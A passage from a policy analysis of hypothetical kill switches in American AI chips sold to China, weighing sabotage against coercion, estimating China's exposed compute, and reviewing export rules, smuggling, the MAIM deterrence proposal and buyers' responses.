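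Crypto AG's customers had no breakdown to investigate, and the operation survived for decades, even after a salesman publicly accused the company. The Newag locks drew attention because they stopped trains, and the researchers presented their findings about 20 months after the first overhauled train failed to start. By then the locks had worked many times. Each operator saw what looked like a fault in its own trains, and some paid Newag to fix it. A kill switch in AI chips might also work more than once if it disabled a few machines at a time and the failures looked accidental.

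No state in these cases is known to have used remote control of equipment to force another state to change its policy. The Newag dispute is commercial, the farm machines were stolen property in a war zone, and the CIA wanted information from Crypto AG's customers. The United States came closest to coercion when it halted aid to Ukraine in 2025, but it did this by publicly withholding support, without sending a command to any machine.

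## What a switch would be worth as leverage

A state could use a kill switch to sabotage a rival's AI work or to coerce the rival. For sabotage, it would have to keep the switch secret until using it, but for coercion it would have to reveal the switch, because the rival can't give in to a threat it doesn't know about. This may be one reason why the earlier cases include no known example of coercion by remote control.

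Sabotage is the simpler use of a switch. The exporter might stop thousands of chips in the first hours of a war, or a few at a time to slow one project. It would not need to make a demand, and any warning would reduce the damage. Coercion requires a demand, a believable threat, and a believable promise that the chips will keep working if the rival complies.

### Why proof weakens the threat

If American officials privately told Beijing they would disable Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres unless China ended a blockade of Taiwan, Chinese officials could not tell whether this was a bluff, since a government without a switch could make the same threat. The Americans could convince them by shutting down a few hundred chips at an announced time. But Chinese engineers could then examine the dead chips, logs and recent updates, and every other owner of Nvidia chips would have a reason to disconnect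 theirs.

The threat would then weaken quickly as owners isolated their chips. If they isolated half of the remaining exposed chips every week, only a sixteenth would still be exposed after four weeks. A one-day deadline would avoid that problem but leave almost no time to negotiate. The Americans would also be tempted to use the switch early, before they lost it. Still, the threat would do China some damage even if nobody carried it out, because chips that answer users over the internet cannot do that job behind an air gap.

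Disclosure would most weaken a switch triggered by a secret command, because the chip's owner could then block the command. A timer built into the silicon would still work after disclosure, because the owner cannot remove it. But once the chip is isolated, the exporter cannot cancel the timer, so China would gain nothing by complying and the timer would be useless for bargaining.

An expiring licence largely avoids the conflict, because everybody knows about the lock and that knowledge does not help the owner get around it. But buyers also know about the lock before they pay. A Chinese company would accept such a chip only if it had no good alternative or got a very low price, and it would try to stockpile licences. The exporter's threat would be credible, but the exporter would lose many of the sales that make the threat matter.

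### When the rival only suspects a switch

China says its officials suspect a switch but cannot confirm it, which is a situation between a secret switch and a proven one. Suspicion might deter China from some actions even if no switch exists. Creating that suspicion also costs the exporter nothing, and Nvidia's denials cannot remove it because a buyer has no way to rule out a hidden circuit.

If an official thinks there is a one in ten chance that a switch exists, and that it could shut down a fifth of the country's compute, the expected loss is 2% of that compute. That alone would hardly deter a government that was prepared to risk a war. Military planners would take the threat more seriously than they would a certain 2% loss, because the shutdown would come when the compute was needed most.

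However, suspicion of a switch is hard to use to deter a specific action, because Washington has never said that it has one and so has not told China which actions would cause it to use it. A war over Taiwan would also end China's supply of new American chips and might destroy the factories that make them. A leader who accepted those losses would probably not be deterred by possibly losing older chips too. Suspicion seems more likely to deter China from buying American chips than from going to war.

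### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known theory of this kind of power comes from two political scientists, Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They observe that companies tend to build global networks around a few hubs because hubs are efficient. A government with authority over a hub can then use it against other countries by watching what passes through it or by cutting them off. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else, and the second the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

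SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions, is one of Farrell and Newman's two main cases. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that lost access had no comparable alternative. The United States and its European allies could monitor SWIFT traffic and exclude countries from the network, as long as they agreed.

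In the other case, the internet, American intelligence agencies collected huge amounts of data from the companies and cables on US territory. But the US government lacked the legal institutions to make American internet companies cut other countries off, so it could only monitor them. A state therefore needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub.

An H20 in a Chinese data centre fits this theory badly. A bank cut off from SWIFT loses its messaging that day, but a Chinese company cut off from Nvidia can keep using the chips it has, because they don't depend on an American hub to run. Farrell and Newman distinguish network power from ordinary dependence between two countries, in which one relies on the other for a product and has no substitute. Ordinary dependence describes China's need for new chips better than its use of old ones.

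The supply of new chips does look like a network with hubs. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC needs ASML's machines. TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, so the United States needs both countries' cooperation to get the full leverage.

A few services connected to chips also fit the theory. Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia some ability to monitor its customers' GPUs. Rented chips fit best, because the data centre's operator can see who its customers are and close their accounts, and the US government can put pressure on the operator.

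An expiring licence would keep a chip dependent on a network even after it was sold, because the chip would need regular signatures from a central hub. The issuer could cut chips off by withholding those signatures, but Washington would still need the legal means to use that power. BIS can already stop exports, but no public rule requires Nvidia to disable chips that its customers have bought.

Farrell and Newman expect countries to respond when others use networks against them, perhaps by isolating themselves, building alternatives or looking for hubs of their own. In one of their examples, which is close to the present case, Washington barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018, and the Chinese government seems to have started a major reassessment of its dependence on foreign chips. An exporter therefore loses some of its power each time it uses that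 power, and even when the target only fears that it will.

### How much of China's compute is American

No one outside China knows exactly how much compute the country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most useful breakdown, counting chips by how they reached Chinese users. It converts the counts into H100 equivalents by comparing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100.

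| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

American chips, legal and smuggled, made up almost exactly half of the compute inside China. The American share would be about 35% if legal purchases and smuggling were both at the low end of their ranges and Chinese production at the high end, and about 77% if the reverse were true.

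Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100 equivalents, would raise the American share to about 55%. That estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of what smugglers divert.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, but that these equal only 224,000 H100s in computing power, or roughly 12% of the compute in China. This comparison understates the H20's value for inference. A switch confined to the H20 could therefore disrupt services for Chinese users far more than it slowed the training of new models.

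The American share of new AI chips in China is falling. The research firm IDC counted 4 million AI chips delivered there in 2025, 55% from Nvidia and 41% from Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia had claimed a 95% share before US sanctions. IDC figures relayed by AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) put Nvidia at 34% (678,000 chips) and Huawei at 28% (572,000) in the first half of 2026.

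These figures count chips without adjusting for computing power. The Nvidia figure of 678,000 is also hard to reconcile with an estimate in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. Most of the 678,000 were presumably weaker models or came by other routes.

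The falling American share of chip sales reduces China's exposure slowly, because the American chips it already has remain in use. The remaining dependence is also concentrated in important work. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk also doubts whether Chinese chips perform as well in practice as their specifications suggest, which would make the American half of the market more valuable than it looks.

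China's rented capacity, by contrast, is growing. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the compute that China rents abroad at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The second figure is a forecast made before Washington's new rule on remote access. Under that forecast, China would have rented as much compute in 2027 as ChinaTalk estimates it had from all sources in early 2026.

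### A calculation of the loss

The damage from a shutdown depends on how much of China's compute comes from American chips, how much of that compute the switch can reach, and how long it takes to replace. The following example is an illustration, not a forecast, and leaves out rented chips.

Suppose half of the compute inside China is American and the switch reaches 40% of that half. A shutdown would then remove a fifth of the total (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), or about 363,000 H100 equivalents on ChinaTalk's figures. If the replacement chips all start working at the end of 12 months, China loses 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months of its total computing work. If they arrive at a steady rate through the year, it loses half as much, 1.2 months.

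| Case | Targeted chips as a share of compute | Share of them reached | Compute lost | Months until restored | Months of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 50% | 40% | 20% | 12 | 2.4 |
| Few American chips | 35% | 40% | 14% | 12 | 1.7 |
| Many American chips | 77% | 40% | 31% | 12 | 3.7 |
| H20s only, all reached | 12% | 100% | 12% | 12 | 1.4 |
| Most owners isolate their chips first | 50% | 10% | 5% | 12 | 0.6 |
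| Owners get the chips working again in a month | 50% | 40% | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Every American chip, slow replacement | 50% | 100% | 50% | 24 | 12 |

The loss depends less on the American share than on how early isolation happens and how quickly the repair is made. Across ChinaTalk's range of estimates for the American share, the loss varies by about a factor of two, while early isolation cuts it to a quarter and a quick repair cuts it to a twelfth. A switch that the exporter can reverse is better for bargaining, but it also leaves the chip intact, so engineers can recover it if they find out how the lock operates.

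The 40% figure is the most speculative. A signed update would reach only the chips whose owners install it. Owners of smuggled chips may be slow to install updates, since they get no official support and have good reason to avoid contact with Nvidia. A trojan in the design would be in both smuggled and legal chips.

Twelve months is a plausible replacement time if China has to rely on its own factories. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need five months to make the equivalent of 363,000 H100s if every chip were a 910C, which ChinaTalk rates at about three-quarters of an H100, and more than 11 months if every chip were the older 910B. But Huawei would have made these chips anyway, and other customers are waiting for them, so using them to fill the gap would postpone the expansion they were meant for.

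Huawei could not easily speed up production. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used assumptions that favoured Huawei and still projected a fall from 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Because Nvidia sells to the whole world, these percentages are a better guide to how the two companies compare than to how long one country would take to recover from an attack.

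Losses would also vary widely around the national average. A company that trained its models entirely on reachable Nvidia chips would lose all its training compute at once, while companies that used Huawei chips would be unaffected. But the Chinese government could order data centres to give the surviving four-fifths of the compute to the work it cared about most, so video recommendations and shopping assistants would lose compute before a military laboratory did.

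Losing 2.4 months of work does not necessarily delay a project by 2.4 months. If China's compute were doubling every year, losing a fifth of it would set it back about four months. For an important project with first claim on the remaining chips, the delay could be a few weeks. Such a delay would matter in a short war, or if two countries were within weeks of the same breakthrough, but it would not remove China from AI development.

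### Ending sales and support

Washington could get some of these effects openly by ending sales again, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. An embargo doesn't affect chips already in China, but it denies China new ones. Officials can also announce, enforce and lift it without revealing any secret.

The threat to stop chip sales has lost much of its force because China now buys few American chips with Washington's permission. Under the case-by-case policy of January 2026, exporters of H200-class chips must, for example, certify that American buyers have enough supply and have a US third party test the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Grunewald's 40,000 H200s are equivalent to about 2% of the compute inside China.

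The US government could also withhold repairs, spare parts and updates, and it has kept that option open. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that "until further notice" the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules to stop using or servicing advanced chips.

Losing the manufacturer's support would hurt a chip owner slowly. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year found at the American supercomputing centre, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose 45 in the first year. Chips that run harder might fail more often, and the owner would also stop getting security fixes and new software. But about half of the American chips in China are smuggled, and ChinaTalk says Nvidia would not service clusters built from them. The owners of those chips already manage without Nvidia's help, although ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can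 fix the hardware.

### Cutting off rented chips

Closing the accounts of all Chinese customers in foreign data centres could immediately remove nearly three times as much compute as the shutdown in the main example. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide 36% of all the compute available to China. The data centre operators control the machines, so they would not need a hidden circuit or a new update to cut off access.

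ChinaTalk seems too pessimistic in believing that the distance to these data centres probably prevents Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training. The heavy data traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building, and engineers in China can supervise the work with a delay of a few hundredths of a second. Chinese rules on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

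The Commerce Department's remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 is a step toward such a cut-off. It requires licences for chips going to data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so around 760 reach the threshold. The limit also applies to linked data centres that share resources, so operators cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several small sites. The rule covers later changes of use too, so a company that imports chips for a Malaysian bank and then rents them to Alibaba may need a licence.

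Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Washington is using their need for new chips to control how they use the chips they already have, without altering the firmware. This is the chokepoint effect in Farrell and Newman's theory.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users, which gives Washington some power to monitor them as well. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화* that Nvidia will apply the rule worldwide. 박 also reports that the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on an export-control list on 23 November, along with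 Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others. Grunewald notes that Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than three times the number of H200s he thinks have reached mainland China under the new licences.

The rule will not remove all of China's rented compute. BIS may grant licences, Chinese customers can hide behind companies in other countries, and Morrison Foerster thinks some of the department's claims about past deals are open to legal challenge. The operators also lose revenue. Still, the cut-off has strong support in Congress. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott called Chinese developers' use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "unacceptable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

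A secret switch has an advantage over these open measures when surprise matters most. It could stop chips inside China within minutes, including ones that no foreign operator controls. For peacetime bargaining, account closures are easier to repeat, reverse and explain.

### What using a switch would cost

Any of these measures could provoke retaliation, and China has a chokepoint of its own. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and weapons. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute with Washington, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks, Ford had to close a factory temporarily because it was short of magnets. China could cut exports much further if it found that the United States had disabled Chinese data centres.

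Fear of China's reaction may already have delayed an American measure much milder than shutting down chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. If officials hesitated to act openly against one rental company, they would need a much stronger reason to shut down hardware inside China.

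A shutdown would also hurt people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The same H20 chip may help a hospital summarise patient records in the morning and answer a shopper's question in the afternoon. An attacker who can identify chips by serial number still cannot tell what each one is doing. Well-run hospitals should have backup procedures, but some patients could still be harmed. The Chinese government might treat the shutdown as an attack on the country.

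The switch would also be dangerous to the United States. If the same circuit or signing key worked on chips everywhere, a thief could use the switch against American data centres. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the world's AI compute is equivalent to 20 million H100s. Even if only half of the compute outside China used affected Nvidia chips, that half would be about ten times the compute of all the American chips inside China. A switch confined to chips made for China would avoid most of this risk, but the H20, the obvious candidate, provides only about 12% of the compute in China.

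If a switch were discovered, Nvidia would lose customers in many countries, since a buyer in Germany or India could not be sure that its own chips didn't have one. The US government would lose influence with those customers. Farrell and Newman, drawing on Drezner, argue that American network power is most likely to decline if allies defect, because they have the money and technology to build alternatives. Using a switch against China would give European governments a concrete reason to defect.

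A state has more to lose from using a kill switch to coerce a rival in peacetime than to sabotage an enemy in war. In war it has already lost most of its trade with the enemy and may accept the rest of the damage, while in peacetime it still has its exports, its supplies of rare earths and its customers' trust to protect. Its rival knows this, which makes a peacetime threat less believable.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

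*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a prominent defence of the idea of disabling a rival's AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose campaign arm supports the Chip Security Act. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

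The paper describes an escalating series of possible attacks, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. Covert sabotage could include insiders tampering with chip factories or hackers spoiling a training run. A switch hidden in exported chips would be another form of it. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is already fairly easy by other means, so their argument doesn't depend on a switch.

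A switch would fit their theory awkwardly, because only the United States could use one. American data centres do not run on Chinese AI chips, so China could not respond with a switch of its own. It would have to use cyberattacks, cut off supplies or threaten physical strikes, and some of those responses are much more dangerous than disabling chips.

The paper recommends treating advanced AI hardware somewhat like material for nuclear weapons, with governments tracking it and preventing smuggling. It also suggests firmware features that could make a chip run only in an approved location or with a valid licence. The stated aim, which China shares, is to keep AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. But the same features could also stop Tencent's chips from working if the issuer withheld its licence. China would have less to fear if several states controlled the licences.

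Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst, replied in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this kind of deterrence may not be stable, because states may be unable to see a rival's progress clearly enough or do lasting enough damage. Both doubts apply to a switch. Turning off a chip does not erase a model saved elsewhere, so the owner can restart the work on surviving chips. The project that worried the Americans most would probably be among the first to move to Chinese hardware or behind an air gap.

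David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, argued that waiting to sabotage a rival until it has largely automated its AI research could be too late, and that outsiders might not notice the automation in time. States would therefore need earlier and more visible limits as triggers for sabotage. Large collections of chips are easier to observe than progress inside a laboratory. For this kind of deterrence, reliable information about where the chips are could be more useful than the ability to turn them off.

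## How China and other buyers respond

Beijing has been suspicious of American chips for more than a year. In that time it has mostly restricted purchases, though it has changed course several times, and Chinese companies have kept trying to buy from Nvidia.

### Chinese purchasing policy since August 2025

The official notices of August 2025 only discouraged companies from buying H20s. In September the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and to cancel their orders, the *Financial Times* reported on 17 September. Several companies had been planning to buy tens of thousands. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips.

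The clearest ban came in November when, according to Reuters, officials told data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% finished had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case about projects that were further along. A government would probably start with such sites whether it feared a shutdown or wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei.

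In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. In mid-January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were refusing to let the chip in, but two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, mainly for large internet companies. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H200 had still earned no revenue in China and that Nvidia did not know whether Beijing would allow imports, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

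In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested (Zafar 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). Analysts thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of training chips temporarily while still aiming for self-sufficiency (cited in Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*). Washington was licensing more buyers that month, but deliveries remained negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

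ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer. The US had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Regulators let companies send chips to Hong Kong, and by early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

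On 17 November 2026 Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter ending 25 October.

That revenue of $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the stockpile would cost $18 billion, and the revenue would cover only about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips in the previous quarter, or other sellers may have brought them in. The stockpile figure, which comes from two anonymous sources, could also be too high.

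Holding chips in Hong Kong does little to protect China from a kill switch, because a switch that could stop an H200 in Shenzhen could also stop it in Hong Kong, and the Chinese company using it would lose the same work. The arrangement does leave more of the mainland market to Chinese chip makers, which is the motive the *Financial Times* gave. The *Straits Times* lists both cybersecurity and industrial policy among Beijing's reasons for restricting the H200, but industrial policy explains the Hong Kong arrangement much better.

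Beijing also wanted companies to put Chinese processors first for inference and use the H200s for training. This division could serve to promote local chips or to limit the damage from a shutdown. Local makers stand to gain most in inference, where their chips can more easily replace Nvidia's. A shutdown would be less disruptive if it hit training, because a company can restart an interrupted run from its last saved copy, whereas customers notice at once when a service goes down.

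### Demand and smuggling

Chinese companies have shown much less caution than their government. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with American export rules. AsiaOne puts their combined list price at over $35 billion, about twice what Nvidia sold in China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Beijing may still stop these orders, as it stopped the RTX Pro 6000D after companies had started testing it. But the three companies are unlikely to have ordered so many cards if they expected them to be switched off.

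Buyers also pay high prices for chips that reach them unofficially. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year before, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. That is more than 750,000 yuan (over $100,000) per chip, including its share of the server. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. Part of the increase reflects Beijing's own restrictions, since companies that cannot import H200s officially compete for the few that get through.

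American prosecutors have described how some chips get to China. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In early 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over a supply of servers. Officials said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips.

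Nvidia's Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, Mollman reports. Huang replied that the statements were not lies and that he believed Megaspeed, the Singapore rental company, had not diverted any hardware. Yet Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspectors got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Huang's admission carries weight because it hurts Nvidia's case against tighter rules, but he did not estimate how many chips had reached China.

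Smuggling chips into China mostly breaks American rules, but some of the recent trade also gets around Chinese ones. Intermediaries have brought in small numbers of H200s by indirect routes while Beijing withholds approval for large imports. The buyers cannot be sure who has handled the hardware, and any kill switch built into the design would still be there. They therefore either think a switch is unlikely or think the chips are worth the risk.

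Purchases by companies like ByteDance are weak evidence about whether a kill switch exists, because these companies can't examine every transistor in an H200 any better than the Chinese government can. The purchases do show how a company weighs a small chance of losing its chips against the certain disadvantage of using worse ones.

Suppose a company can spend the same money on Nvidia chips or on Chinese chips that do 30% less useful work, and will keep either for four years. If it estimates a 2% chance each year that the Nvidia chips will be permanently shut down, the chance over four years is about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). On average a shutdown would come about halfway through, so the company would expect to lose about 4% of the work. With the Chinese chips it would lose 30% for certain. The Chinese chips would be the better buy only if the company put the chance of a shutdown over the four years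 above 60%.

The state faces a different problem because a shutdown would hit many companies at once. A company whose chips fail can rent capacity from another, but not if everyone's chips have stopped. A company has no reason to consider that wider harm, or the harm to the country if the shutdown comes during a war. It may even worry less about a shutdown that hits its competitors equally hard, whereas if it uses slower chips, it risks falling behind them every day.

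Chinese companies and their government could agree on the odds of a kill switch and still make different choices. Beijing's limits force companies to consider a national risk they would otherwise ignore, much as a bank regulator makes banks hold more capital than they would choose to. But the limits also benefit Huawei, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much of the policy is meant to reduce the risk and how much is meant to help Huawei.

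### How far Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's

Comparing the chips helps explain Beijing's policy. The Nvidia figures below are from the company's published specifications, and the figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C are analysts' estimates from 2025.

| Chip | 16-bit calculations per second | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 trillion | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
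| Nvidia H200 | 989 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

The 910C has more than five times the H20's computing power but slower memory. A Chinese company that switched from the H20 to the 910C would gain at training and might lose a little at inference. The H200 is better than the 910C on every measure, and the difference is probably larger in practice because most AI programs are written for Nvidia's software. Chinese chips had not matched the H200 by November 2026, according to AsiaOne. Beijing could therefore reject the H20 without losing much, but rejecting the H200 slows China's best AI laboratories.

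Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but used almost four times as much electricity. China can build power stations quickly, so the extra power use may be acceptable. A bigger obstacle is that Huawei cannot make enough chips.

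IDC's figure of 572,000 Huawei chips for the first half of 2026 shows that production is already substantial. Among other Chinese companies, Cambricon and Hygon sell AI chips, Alibaba and Baidu design their own, and The Straits Times links to a report that DeepSeek is developing one. IDC still had Nvidia as the largest single supplier in the first half of the year, so James's headline claim that homemade chips "corner the China market" is too strong.

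These chips also depend on foreign parts and machines. When the research company TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C in 2025, it found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had apparently stockpiled both before American restrictions cut off the supply. SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, can make the dies, but it relies on machines from ASML and American and Japanese companies, and it cannot buy ASML's most advanced ones. Memory remains Huawei's most serious shortage, though the company announced in September 2025 that its next generation of chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design.

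If China replaced Nvidia chips with Huawei chips, the United States could still slow production of new chips by restricting memory, machines and spare parts, but it could not use Nvidia's signing key to shut down chips that Huawei had already made. A government that mainly feared sudden sabotage could reasonably prefer Huawei chips, even if it meant having less compute for several years.

### Buyers in other countries

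Other governments face similar pressure from Washington, but most have no domestic supplier comparable to Huawei. The Gulf states have largely accepted American conditions to get the chips. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sold its investments in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. In those negotiations, the buyers worried mainly about whether they would get the licences at all.

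Chip supply is still uncertain. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states. A buyer there who met every American condition in 2025 still depends on the next decision in Washington.

Malaysia tried to reassure the United States in July 2025 by requiring companies to obtain a permit before exporting or transshipping American AI chips. In May, a deputy minister had announced a plan to use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips for a national AI project. The minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later, after officials in Washington had taken notice. The episode suggests that Malaysia was interested in a second supplier but didn't want to face the political consequences.

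Malaysia still faced stricter checks despite its efforts. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia, under pressure from Washington, cut its list of authorised customers in Asia in 2026, and sent inspectors and telephoned buyers to see whether their businesses were genuine. The new licence and Fleet Intelligence requirements followed in November. The licence rule exempts qualifying American-owned users, so a Malaysian company now has more trouble buying the same chip in Malaysia than an American competitor does. This disadvantage could give Malaysian companies more reason to look for other suppliers than the location check does.

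In Europe, the debate is mainly about the US openly cutting off access to its technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have let ten EU countries buy AI chips freely and limited the other 17. The European Commission objected, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May before companies had to comply. The same month the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. European politicians have since often cited the case as a reason to depend less on American technology.

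Europe's rhetoric has changed far more than its hardware. JUPITER, the large supercomputer that Germany inaugurated in September 2025, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia superchips. The project also planned a smaller section with general-purpose processors from the French company SiPearl, but these cannot replace GPUs, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. European governments may trust Washington less than they did, but they don't yet have another supplier for a machine like JUPITER.

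### Would wide sales preserve American influence?

Huang and parts of the Trump administration argue that the United States keeps more influence by selling chips than by withholding them. Customers who build on Nvidia's chips write software for them, train engineers to use them and buy the next generation. If Nvidia leaves, those customers give Huawei the money and experience to improve. According to JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026), Huang told senators on 3 December that decoupling from China would "immediately concede 40-50-60% of the world to China" and that America would never be allowed to win it back.

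Huang did not explain those percentages in the exchange that JC Post quotes. They make sense only if many other countries would follow China, and so far few seem able to. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering buyers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand of an older Ascend chip and had not completed any deals. As long as Huawei cannot meet demand in China, it has few chips to export. The claim that a lost market never comes back also looks doubtful, because a year after the Chinese government told Chinese companies to stop buying a similar product, they ordered 3 million Nvidia cards.

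Huang's argument about the long run is stronger. Chinese chip makers earn more and learn faster when Beijing or Washington keeps Nvidia out, and engineers who have to adapt their programs to Huawei chips eventually become good at it. Restrictions can therefore produce the competitor the United States wants to avoid, though this may take many years. Supporters of export controls, such as Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, can reply that those years matter most, and that China's government was promoting its own chips before the controls began.

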